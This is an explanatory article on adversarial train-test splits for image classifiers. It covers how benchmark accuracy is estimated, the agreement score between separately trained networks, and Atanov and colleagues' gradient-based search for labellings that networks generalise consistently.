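# Adversarial train-test splits for image classifiers: how they are built and what they say about benchmark accuracy

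## How image classifiers are trained, tested and scored

An adversarial train-test split divides a labelled image dataset into a training part and a test part, chosen so that a neural network trained on the first does badly on the second. The images and their labels are unchanged. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022), from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (EPFL), describes such a split for a dataset of celebrity photographs. A network ordinarily identifies hair colour (blond or not) in these photographs correctly 94% of the time, but networks of the same kind got 42% on the adversarial split, worse than tossing a coin. How much this should concern people who rely on benchmark scores depends on what those scores measure.

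### Fitting a network and scoring it

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means finding values for the weights that give the right labels on a set of example images, called the training set.

The weights start out random. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. A loss function measures how poor the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of images, works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes all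 the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs.

The network's architecture together with this procedure, random choices included, is the *learning algorithm*. Because the starting weights and the order of the images vary by chance, two runs on the same data end with different weights. (How often two such networks still give the same answer on new images is what the agreement score measures, and adversarial splits rest on it.)

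A low loss on the training set doesn't show that a network can classify new images. Atanov and his co-authors use the word *task* for any assignment of labels to a fixed set of images, whether or not it means anything to a person. For some tasks, they labelled each of 45,000 training images 0 or 1 at random. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), and after 100 epochs it made no errors on those images. The labels had no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorised them, and its answers on new images should be no better than chance. Classifiers are therefore scored on a test set, a collection of labelled images that played no part in training. Test accuracy is the share of those images on which the network's answer matches the label.

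### What a random split estimates

Researchers usually create a test set by shuffling the labelled images and setting some aside. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls dividing data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

The justification is statistical. Imagine a source of labelled images, D: every picture that a certain way of searching, filtering and labelling would ever turn up. What one would like to know about a classifier f is its error rate over the whole of D, the probability that f(x) ≠ y for an image x with label y from that source. Call it L_D. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has all of D. The error rate on a test set S is easy to compute:

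L_S = (number of images in S with f(x) ≠ y) / (number of images in S)

Test accuracy is 1 − L_S. If S is a random draw from D, and nobody used S to build f, then L_S differs from L_D only by chance. An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most half a percentage point for n = 10,000. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point or less for a test set of that size, and a 99.99% interval of ±2 points.

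A random split gives a reliable estimate of a classifier's average accuracy on further images from the same source. Because the average weights each kind of image by how common it is, a classifier can fail on every image of a rare kind and lose very little accuracy. The estimate is also not guaranteed to hold if the proportions change between the test set and the place of use. Bao and Barzilay (2022) make this point in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, as an argument against using random splits to check generalisation.

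"Same source" turns out to be stricter than it sounds. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two famous benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find out why, they broke the difference between error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ into three pieces, where D′ is the source that the new images really came from:

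L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Sampling luck, L_D′ − L_S′, is far too small to explain drops of this size. The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, would arise if researchers tuned their models against the same test set for years. If this tuning had caused the drops, the latest models should have gained least on the new images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. This check would miss a constant loss from tuning that was equal for all models, as the paper acknowledges. The most likely remaining explanation is the distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, which means the old and new test images came from slightly different distributions.

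In the same paper, Recht and colleagues also tested how the selection of images affects accuracy. The ImageNet procedure asks paid online workers to pick out the images that show a given class, and some images get nearly every worker's vote while others get fewer. From a single pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets that differed only in how popular the images had been with the workers, then removed wrong labels by hand. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the least popular set and 3.2 on the middle one, and rose by 2.1 on the most popular. Changing how they chose among correctly labelled photographs therefore shifted average accuracy by about 14 points.

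The ranking of the models hardly changed. Benchmarks are usually defended on the grounds that they rank models reliably even if the scores themselves are fragile. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, broadly accepts this defence and reports that many later studies found stable rankings under other changes of data. But it also cites work in which accuracy on the old and new test sets was uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

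### Three datasets and their official splits

Most of the evidence on adversarial splits comes from three datasets, each with an official split made in a different way.

CIFAR-10 is the smallest of these datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images come from a much larger collection of tiny pictures that search engines had returned for various nouns, and paid students picked out the ones that showed the class. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with exactly 1,000 randomly selected from each class. The split is therefore random except for the matched class counts.

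CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, had a professional labelling company mark each photograph for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as eyeglasses, smiling, male and blond hair. Each attribute can serve as a separate classification task on the same images. The task a network is trained and tested on is its *target task*, which in the adversarial-split experiments on CelebA is blond hair. Blond hair is not one of the harder attributes. Liu and colleagues' system reached 95% accuracy on it, compared with 66% on "oval face". The 95% is hard to interpret without the class balance, because a classifier that always answers "not blond" is correct for every person who isn't blond.

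The dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow gives the exact counts as 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 19,962 for testing. Liu and colleagues split the images by person rather than at random. They used the images of the first 8,000 people to train their networks, those of another 1,000 to train a simpler classifier on top, and those of the remaining thousand or so for testing. Later users made the second group the validation set. *Improving Facial Attribute Prediction using Semantic Segmentation* (2017) confirms that no person appears in more than one part. There are about twenty photographs of each person, so shuffling the images would put almost everyone in both the training and test sets, and a network could then do well on hair colour partly by recognising faces it had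 trained on.

ImageNet is the largest of the three. The full collection has about 14 million images, but the name usually refers to the subset used for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents this subset. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). The organisers found candidate images by entering each class name and its translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian into search engines, then had several online workers vote on each image. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

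The training images came from the existing ImageNet collection. The organisers collected more images in a separate round, using the same strategy, and divided them at random into validation and test sets. They keep the test labels secret, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation set and treat it as the test set, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes. For example, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) tests on the 50,000 validation images and sets aside 50,000 training images for validation. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice among the 1,000 classes matches the label. Top-5 accuracy accepts a match anywhere in the network's first five choices.

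Of the three official splits, only CIFAR-10's is a random division of a single pool. Atanov and colleagues use none of them for their CelebA and ImageNet comparison. Instead, they divide the data into equal halves, once at random and once adversarially, so the right baseline for an adversarial result is accuracy on the random halves, not a published leaderboard score.

### Polar bears on grass

With a random split, the test images also share any accidental regularities in the training images. Bao and Barzilay illustrate this with two white, furry animals, the polar bear and the samoyed (a breed of sled dog). In photographs, polar bears mostly stand on snow and samoyeds mostly on grass. If this were always true in the training images, a network could separate the classes by the look of the animal or by the ground. Both rules would fit every training image, so the loss would not distinguish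 between them. They would give different answers only on an image such as a polar bear on grass, which the background rule would label "samoyed".

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of labeled training images, so the learning algorithm determines which one the trained network follows. Its tendency to prefer some of these rules over others is called *inductive bias*. Without this bias, the algorithm would have no basis for classifying a new image. The bias becomes a problem when it favors a rule other than the one people intended, such as classifying an object by its background. The background is then a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not in the test images.

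On that definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on the split. For example, a dataset might have 500 photographs of each of two animals, with 25 of each taken on the "wrong" ground. If the dataset is split in half at random, the test half will contain about 25 of these exceptions among its 500 images, and a network that looks only at the ground will score about 95%. Snow predicts polar bears in that test set, so nobody could tell from the score that the network has learned nothing about bears. If the test half instead contains all 50 exceptions, the same rule scores 90%, and on the exceptions alone it scores zero.

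Someone who knows about the snow can arrange this by hand. Datasets for which nobody has a list of such cues are harder and more interesting. How does accuracy change if the split is chosen deliberately instead of at random, while the two parts stay similar in size and mix of labels so that the network can't fail just because it has too few examples?

Adversarial splits and adversarial examples make a classifier fail in different ways. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly and alters its pixels until the answer changes. Recht and colleagues point out that the alteration has to be finely tuned, since networks withstand random changes to the pixels much better. An adversarial split uses ordinary photographs with their original labels, any of which could have turned up in a random test set. Whoever builds the split chooses only which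 of them the network trains on.

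## The agreement score: do separately trained networks give the same answers?

Two networks trained separately on the same labelled images end with different weights but give the same answers on those images, since both have fitted the labels. They may give different answers on new images. The agreement score is the share of new images on which their answers match.

### From a task to a score

A task on a fixed set X of N images is a function τ that labels each image 0 or 1. (Tasks with more than two labels work the same way.) "Blond or not" is a task on the CelebA photographs, and so is the result of tossing a coin for each photograph. N images have 2^N possible tasks, and almost none of them would mean anything to a person.

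Now divide X into training images X_tr and test images X_te, and write f(x; w) for the answer that a network with weights w gives on image x. A task doesn't determine one set of weights but a distribution over weights, from which each training run is one draw. Atanov and colleagues define the agreement score of τ as

AS(τ) = E over w₁, w₂ of ( E over x in X_te of [f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂)] )

where E stands for an average. The square bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The inner average runs over the test images, and the outer one over pairs of networks trained independently on X_tr with the labels τ. To measure it:

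1. Label the training images according to τ.
2. Train a network on them from random starting weights.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same labelled images, with fresh random choices.
4. Run both networks on the test images and count how often they give the same answer.

More pairs give a better estimate of the average.

This procedure does not use the test labels. The task affects the score only through the weights, which depend only on the training labels.

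The agreement score depends on how balanced the answers are. If two networks each answer 1 on half the images, independently of each other, they match half the time, so chance level is 0.5. If each independently answers 0 on 90% of the images, they match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. A score of 0.82, which would be impressive on a balanced task, is then no better than chance.

### Human labels against coin tosses

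Atanov and colleagues tried the score on CIFAR-10. They split the 50,000 official training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. For the human-labelled tasks, they divided the ten classes into two groups of five, so a network might have to tell airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from the other five classes. The grouping is arbitrary, but the label still depends on what the picture shows. There are 252 ways to choose the five classes that get label 1, and they picked 20 of these at random. They compared these with 20 randomly labelled tasks, the ones that ResNet-18 memorised within 100 epochs. ResNet-18 also fitted the human-labelled tasks without error.

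On the test images, pairs of networks trained on human-labelled tasks gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while pairs trained on random labels agreed close to 50% of the time. The random tasks are a fair sample of all possible labellings of the training images, so a typical labelling has low agreement and high agreement is rare. But there are 2^45,000 possible labellings, so even a tiny fraction of them could include a great many *high-agreement tasks* that no person has ever thought of.

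Human labels don't guarantee a high score either. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, human-labelled tasks built in the same way scored below 0.65. Atanov and colleagues suspect the scores are low because the dataset has many similar classes, and a random grouping often puts two of them on opposite sides.

The gap between human and random labels also appeared with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes the picture as a flat list of 3,072 numbers and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into small patches and learns how to relate them. Both had lower scores than ResNet-18, but the gap was still wide. The lower scores make sense on a small dataset, because a convolutional network like ResNet-18 starts with useful assumptions about images that the other two have to learn.

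With fewer training images, the agreement score falls on human-labelled tasks but rises on random labels. The fall is expected, because chance then influences the result more than the data does. Atanov and colleagues suggest that the rise may occur because a network's weights barely change from their starting values when it has to fit only a few random labels. Two such networks are still similar to each other, so their agreement has little to do with the labels. The two kinds of task remained distinguishable at every training-set size they tried, but a raw score from a very small set is hard to interpret without a random-label score from a set of the same size.

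They also tested which sources of randomness matter. Two runs can differ in their starting weights, in the order of the training images, and in tiny rounding errors on the graphics processor, which does many sums in parallel and not always in the same order. With all three fixed, the two networks are identical and the score is 1. Letting any one of them vary, even just the rounding errors, brought back the same gap between human and random labels. A plausible explanation is that human labels determine most of the answers on new images whatever the run, but random labels do nothing to determine them, so a tiny difference early in training can grow until it changes an answer.

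The agreement score needs no test labels, so it can be measured even on images with no correct answer, such as a patch of gravel that a network has to group with either frogs or trucks. Atanov and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 as the training data and measured agreement on textures, satellite images, flowers, house numbers and other unrelated pictures. Networks trained on human-labelled tasks still agreed more than networks trained on random labels, although their scores varied considerably between datasets.

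### What agreement guarantees about accuracy

Agreement and accuracy constrain each other, but loosely. Atanov and colleagues state the relation as a pair of inequalities, their Proposition 1. Let h be any labelling of the test images: the true labels, their opposites, or coin tosses. Write ACC(h) for the share of test images on which a trained network's answer matches h, averaged over many training runs. Let ĥ be the majority labelling, which gives each test image the answer that most trained networks give. Then for every h,

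ACC(ĥ) ≥ AS ≥ 2 · ACC(h) − 1

To prove the left-hand inequality, pick one trained network and call its weights w₂. Its answers on the test images are themselves a labelling of those images. How often does another trained network match that labelling? On any single image, the chance of matching a given label is at most the chance of matching the more popular one, which is the label in ĥ. So no labelling does better than ĥ on any image, and none does better on average:

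ACC(ĥ) ≥ E over w₁ of ( E over x of [f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂)] )

This holds for every w₂, so it still holds after averaging over w₂, which turns the right-hand side into AS. For example, if 70% of trained networks answer 1 on an image, a network matches the majority label with probability 0.7, and two networks agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

For the right-hand inequality, look at one test image and one pair of networks. Let a and b be the two answers and c the label that h gives. Then

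[a = b] ≥ [a = c] + [b = c] − 1

If both answers match c, they match each other, and the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 1. If only one matches c, it becomes 0 ≥ 0. If neither does, the right-hand side is −1, so the inequality always holds. When we average over all images and pairs, the left-hand side becomes AS and each bracket on the right becomes ACC(h), so AS ≥ 2 · ACC(h) − 1.

Now put in some numbers. Networks that get blond hair right 94% of the time, as on the random CelebA split, must have an agreement score of at least 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88. Each is wrong on 6% of the images, so they can differ on at most 12%. (The true floor is slightly higher with two labels, because two wrong answers are then the same answer. If every image had the same 6% chance of error, the score would be 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.887, and uneven chances only raise it.)

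We can infer much less about accuracy from agreement. An agreement score of 0.85 guarantees that the networks predict *some* labelling of the test images with at least 85% accuracy, but that labelling is ĥ, the networks' own majority answers, which need not match the labels a person would give. For the true labels, the right-hand inequality caps accuracy at (1 + 0.85)/2 = 92.5%. Applying the same inequality to the opposite labels gives a lower bound of 7.5%, and the agreement score doesn't narrow the range any further.

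The agreement score doesn't depend on the test labels, so two networks can agree on nearly every image and both be wrong. If every test label in the blond-hair task were swapped, accuracy would drop from 94% to 6%, but the networks' answers would stay the same and the agreement score would still be at least 0.88. An adversarial split can come close to the same result with correct labels, by selecting test images whose true labels are the opposite of what the networks have learned to answer.

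A low score is more informative than a high one because it limits how high accuracy can be, while a high score doesn't ensure high accuracy. If AS is 0.5, for example, no labelling of the test images can be predicted with more than 75% accuracy.

### Agreement as a measure of variance

Statisticians often split a classifier's expected error into bias, which is how far the typical answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from run to run. Agreement depends only on the variance. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, writes out the link for a standard definition of variance from Kohavi and Wolpert. If a share q_k of trained networks answers k on some image, the variance on that image is ½(1 − Σ q_k²). Two networks disagree on it with probability 1 − Σ q_k², which is twice the variance. AS therefore equals 1 minus twice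 the average variance, provided the variance includes only the sources of randomness that the score does. Changing the test labels changes the bias but not AS.

Variance usually includes the effect of drawing a different training set, whereas the agreement score keeps the training set fixed. Nikolaou points to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. This rule involves no randomness, so two runs on the same data always agree and its agreement score would be 1 on every task, even one whose labels were set by coin tosses. Its answers on new images would still change if someone tossed the coins again. The score can therefore distinguish between tasks only when the learning algorithm has some randomness.

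*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) uses nearly the same name for a different quantity. It defines the agreement of an image as the largest share of networks that give it the same label. If seven out of ten networks label a picture "cat", its agreement is 0.7, whether or not it shows a cat. With enough networks, the average agreement over the test images is the accuracy on the majority labelling, ACC(ĥ), so it is at least as high as the agreement score.

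Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and found that they gave almost the same answers throughout training, even on images they got wrong. After the first few epochs, all the networks misclassified most of the images and correctly classified the same small fraction. As training went on, they learned the remaining images in much the same order. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, different networks memorised the images in different orders. Shared mistakes can therefore appear in networks trained on ordinary datasets, without an adversarial split. Language models share mistakes too. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge factual claims, and in some comparisons up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

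### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

On ordinary test sets, disagreement between networks is a surprisingly good guide to their error rate, even though the networks share so many mistakes.

Rewritten in terms of errors, the right-hand inequality means that two networks with error rate ε disagree on between 0 and 2ε of the test images. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had noticed that networks trained on separate samples of data disagree at a rate close to ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that this nearly holds even when both networks are trained on exactly the same data, as they are for the agreement score. The figures below are their averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

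| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Someone with unlabelled images could apparently estimate a network's error rate to within a few percentage points by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree on those images.

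Let e be the share of trained networks that get a particular image wrong. With two labels, a random pair of networks disagrees on that image with probability 2e(1 − e). This is 18% whether e is 0.1 or 0.9, which is nearly twice the error rate in the first case and a fifth of it in the second. Disagreement therefore overstates the error on images that most networks get right and understates it on images that most get wrong. Over a whole test set, the disagreement rate equals the error rate only if these differences cancel out.

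Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that disagreement equals error only on average. It is larger than error on many images and smaller on many others, and the differences cancel. This rules out the simple explanation that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess, because disagreement would then equal error on each image.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the networks' average error equals the chance that two of them disagree if the networks, taken as a group, are calibrated. Being calibrated means that among all the images where a share q of the networks answers 0, a share q has the true label 0. If q is 0.8, a fifth of the networks are wrong on the 80% of these images with true label 0, and four-fifths are wrong on the other 20%. The average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance that two networks disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2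 = 0.32. Both quantities equal 2q(1 − q) for every q, so they are also equal over the whole test set. The proof holds for any type of network and any source of test images, provided the networks are calibrated as a group on those images.

The argument depends mostly on that last condition, calibration. Checking it means comparing the networks' answers with the true labels of the test images, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues accept the point in the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also observe that the expected disagreement is the group's *predicted* error, which is the error the networks would have if the true labels were distributed in the same way as their own answers.

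Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its own test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10, but error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. They conclude that the pattern is real but that the calibration theorem doesn't explain it. This seems fair, since the theorem's bound is loose even on ordinary data. For networks that differed only in starting weights, Jiang and colleagues' measure of calibration error allowed a gap of about 10 points between disagreement and error, while the real gap was 3.

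For adversarial splits, the calibration condition is useful mainly because it shows what would make the estimate fail. If every network answers 0 on a batch of images whose true label is 1, then q is 1 but none of the images has label 0, which violates the condition. Disagreement is zero even though the error rate is 100%.

### When the test images come from elsewhere

Estimating accuracy without labels would be most useful when the new images differ from the training images, but the evidence for that case is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. When the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of styles. It did not match for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for those trained on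 sketches and tested on photographs.

When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on familiar test images against their accuracy on shifted ones, the points often lie on a straight line after a standard rescaling of the axes. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of networks also lies on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and that agreement doesn't form a line when accuracy doesn't. Fitting the agreement line requires no labels for the shifted images, so researchers can use it to predict a network's accuracy on them from its accuracy on familiar labelled images.

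On ten shifted datasets, the best version of this method missed the true accuracy by 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points on average. Using raw agreement as the estimate missed by 2.6 to 9.0 points. The line method did worst on Camelyon17 (cancer-tissue images) and second worst on iWildCam (wildlife camera photographs), the two datasets where Baek and colleagues found no strong line. A user can at least see from the agreement plot that the method is unreliable there. Baek and colleagues have no proof that the lines should coincide, and the slopes and intercepts matched only for neural networks, not for other kinds of classifier. The shifts they tested were rebuilt test sets, artificial fog and snow, and changes in where or how the images were taken. An adversarial split is a harsher case, because its maker picks test images that go against what the network learned.

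Nikolaou recently showed that disagreement between models trained on separate samples equals error when their answers on an image vary in the same way as the labels of such images. The nearest-neighbour rule roughly satisfies this. In an artificial problem where 15% of the labels were impossible to predict, two nearest-neighbour classifiers disagreed on 30% of inputs and were wrong on 27%. Random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, disagreed on only 1.4% and were wrong on 15.4%, because averaging removed most of the variation in their answers but couldn't remove the noise in the labels. Disagreement therefore tracks error above the lowest achievable rate, and only if the majority answer is right, a condition that a successful adversarial split violates.

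Models can also agree because they are all equally ignorant. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict a number, and start from an identity for the average squared difference D between two of them:

D = 2 · (MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 · MSE_avg)

MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the two models' average squared errors, and MSE_avg is the error of a third model that predicts the midpoint of their predictions. D is large only if averaging the models would greatly reduce the error. If both models are bad and their average is just as bad, D is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a learner combines a few models drawn from a pool where nearly every model is useless and one is perfect. Two such learners will almost certainly both miss the perfect model, and they will agree closely despite having large errors.

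Agreement guarantees accuracy if one of the two models has a known error rate. If a network disagrees with a second model on 3% of images, and the second model is wrong on at most 5%, the network is wrong on at most 8%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) applies this by training a substitute model with a tight proven bound on its error, keeping its disagreement with the target network small, and adding the disagreement rate to the error bound. Agreement between two runs of the same learning algorithm gives no such guarantee, because neither run comes with a known error rate.

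Extending such guarantees to shifted data is harder. One approach starts from the network's error on familiar images and adds an allowance for the new ones. To find the allowance, researchers search for a second model that agrees with the network on the familiar images and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new ones. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search stops short of the largest disagreement, the bound is tighter than it should be, and the network's true error can exceed it.

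## How labellings with high agreement are found

In what Atanov and colleagues call the green pixel task, each CIFAR-10 image is labelled using only the green value at one fixed pixel position. An image gets label 1 if that value is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't, with the threshold chosen so that half the images get each label. The task's agreement score is about 0.98, compared with the 0.85 or so that they measured for groupings of the human labels, and a network trained on it labels 96% of new images correctly. A person comparing the two sets of images would find frogs, trucks and ships in both and see no pattern.

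Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network could do fairly well on this task by using the general colour of the area around the chosen pixel. To test whether the network did this, Atanov and colleagues replaced every pixel except the chosen one with random noise, and accuracy hardly changed. When they instead randomised only the chosen pixel, accuracy fell to 50%, which showed that the network had learned the exact rule.

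Networks trained on ordinary labels can also use cues that people don't see. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports a test in which only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image remained visible. Networks still classified these images very accurately, while people got 19% of them right, compared with about 94% for whole images. Guessing would give 10%, and people probably did better because a patch of blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

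Atanov and colleagues wrote the rule for the green pixel task themselves. The task shows that high-agreement tasks can be meaningless to people, but finding tasks that nobody has thought of requires a search.

### Searching with gradients

Atanov and colleagues start from one labelling and improve it little by little, a method they call *task discovery*. It keeps the learning algorithm fixed and changes the labels, whereas ordinary training changes the weights to fit fixed labels. Trying labellings one at a time would be hopeless, because nearly all of the 2^45,000 possibilities score at chance and each score requires training two networks.

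A labelling can't be improved gradually if every label must be 0 or 1, so the search uses a third network, the *task network*, to produce the labels. It takes an image x and outputs a soft label t_θ(x), a number between 0 and 1, where θ stands for the task network's weights. A small change in θ shifts all the labels slightly. This barely restricts the possible labellings, because a large enough network can fit any labelling of the training images. At the end of the search, a cut-off turns the soft labels into zeros and ones.

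One round of the search goes like this:

1. Give two fresh networks random starting weights.
2. Take a batch of 512 training images and measure how much the two networks' outputs on it differ.
3. Label the batch with the task network, and train both networks for one step on those soft labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times, adding up the differences.
5. Calculate how the total would respond to a small change in θ, and change θ in the direction that lowers it.

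The last step is the unusual one. A single training step for a network with weights w is

w_new = w − α · ∇_w loss(w, t_θ)

where ∇_w loss is the gradient of the loss on the current batch and α sets the size of the step. The labels t_θ appear on the right-hand side, so the new weights are a function of θ. The weights after the second step depend on θ twice, through that step's labels and through the weights left by the first step. Fifty steps make a very long formula, but every part of it is differentiable, so the chain rule still gives the effect of θ on the final disagreement. This is called meta-optimisation, because one optimisation (of the labels) contains another (of the weights).

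The full agreement score would be far too expensive to treat this way, so the search uses a cheaper version.

| | Full agreement score | Version used in the search | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of agreement | Share of identical answers | Cross-entropy between the two outputs | Counting matches gives no gradient |
| Labels | 0 or 1 | Soft labels | The search can change them gradually |
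| Training method | Adam, which keeps running averages for every weight | Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Less memory, and more stable in this setting |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | At most 50 steps | Time and memory |

Fifty batches of 512 make 25,600 images, a little over half the training set, so no image appears twice. Each batch can therefore serve as test data just before the two networks train on it, which is why step 2 comes before step 3. To save memory, the program recalculates intermediate results when it needs them instead of storing them all, and the whole search fits on one 40-gigabyte graphics card.

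Fifty steps are far too few to train a ResNet-18 fully, but the gap in agreement between human and random labels appears early in training, and the search only has to rank labellings. Atanov and colleagues compared the 50-step score with the full score and found a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that both put the labellings in exactly the same order. They also used the full score to evaluate the labellings that the search found, so an error in the 50-step score could make the search miss a good labelling but would not lead them to report a bad one as good.

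### From one task to many

Labelling every image 0 gives a perfect agreement score, because any two networks trained on those labels will agree on every image. Starting the search from several different points doesn't help much to find different tasks, since in preliminary runs it kept arriving at similar tasks or even the same one. Atanov and colleagues therefore search for a set of tasks at once and penalise similarity between them.

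They define the similarity of two tasks τ₁ and τ₂ as

sim(τ₁, τ₂) = max( share of images with τ₁ = τ₂ , share of images with τ₁ ≠ τ₂ )

Similarity is the larger of two shares, the images on which the tasks' labels match and those on which they differ, because the names 0 and 1 are interchangeable. If two tasks give the same label to 30% of the images, swapping 0 and 1 in one task makes them match on 70%, so the similarity is 0.7 either way. The lowest possible value is 0.5, when knowing an image's label in one task doesn't help in guessing its label in the other.

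The search then looks for the set T that maximises

(average of AS(t) over the tasks t in T) − λ · L_sim(T)

L_sim is a differentiable approximation of similarity, and λ sets its weight. If λ were zero, the best set would be a single high-agreement task repeated many times. A very large λ would make the tasks all different, but some would have low agreement. In practice, agreement mostly stayed high even when similarity was close to its minimum. The penalty also avoids the all-zeros problem, because lopsided labellings all resemble one another.

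Training a separate network for every task in the set would take too much computation, so the tasks share an encoder e. It turns each image into d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space (d = 32 in the main experiment). Each hyperplane, or flat cut, through the origin of that space defines a task, with label 1 for images on one side and label 0 for those on the other. The search adjusts the encoder until tasks defined this way generally have high agreement.

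To keep these tasks different from one another, the penalty spreads the points out:

L_sim = log E exp( α · cos(e(x₁), e(x₂)) )

Here E is the average over random pairs of images, α is a constant (not the step size above), and the cosine is 1 when two points lie in the same direction from the origin and −1 when they lie in opposite directions. The exponential makes pairs with similar directions count most, so the loss is lowest when the directions are spread evenly over a sphere.

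When d = 2, the images lie evenly around a circle, and any line through the centre puts half of them on each side, so the labels are balanced. Two perpendicular lines divide the circle into quarters. The two tasks they define give the same label in one pair of opposite quarters and different labels in the other pair, so their similarity is exactly 0.5. The same reasoning works in 32 dimensions, where 32 cuts can all be perpendicular to one another. Atanov and colleagues used only those 32 cuts during the search, picking one at random in each round, and found this was enough for other cuts to give high-agreement tasks too.

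### What the search found

The 32 tasks from the main CIFAR-10 run had an average similarity of 0.51, almost the minimum. Their full agreement scores were about as high as those of the human-labelled tasks. A ResNet-18 can therefore learn many unrelated groupings of the same photographs and extend them to new images about as consistently as it extends groupings of the human classes.

Some of the discovered tasks are easy to describe. In one, the clearest examples of label 1 are pictures with blue sky or water, and the clearest examples of label 0 are orange. Colour tasks like this were most obvious in a smaller run with d = 8, and the tasks became harder to interpret as d increased. The published examples make the tasks look somewhat clearer than they are, because Atanov and colleagues chose the images that the task network labelled most confidently.

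Atanov and colleagues let visitors to their project page guess the labels of further images. They expect most people to do no better than chance on some of the tasks there with an agreement score of around 0.88. They give no results from human participants, so the evidence that these tasks are hard for people is informal, but it is consistent with a test of which pixels mattered. For each image, they found the 5% of pixels that most influenced the task network's answer. For a network trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classes, these pixels were concentrated near the centre, because the object is usually there. For the discovered tasks with d = 32, they were scattered across the image. The method finds where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them.

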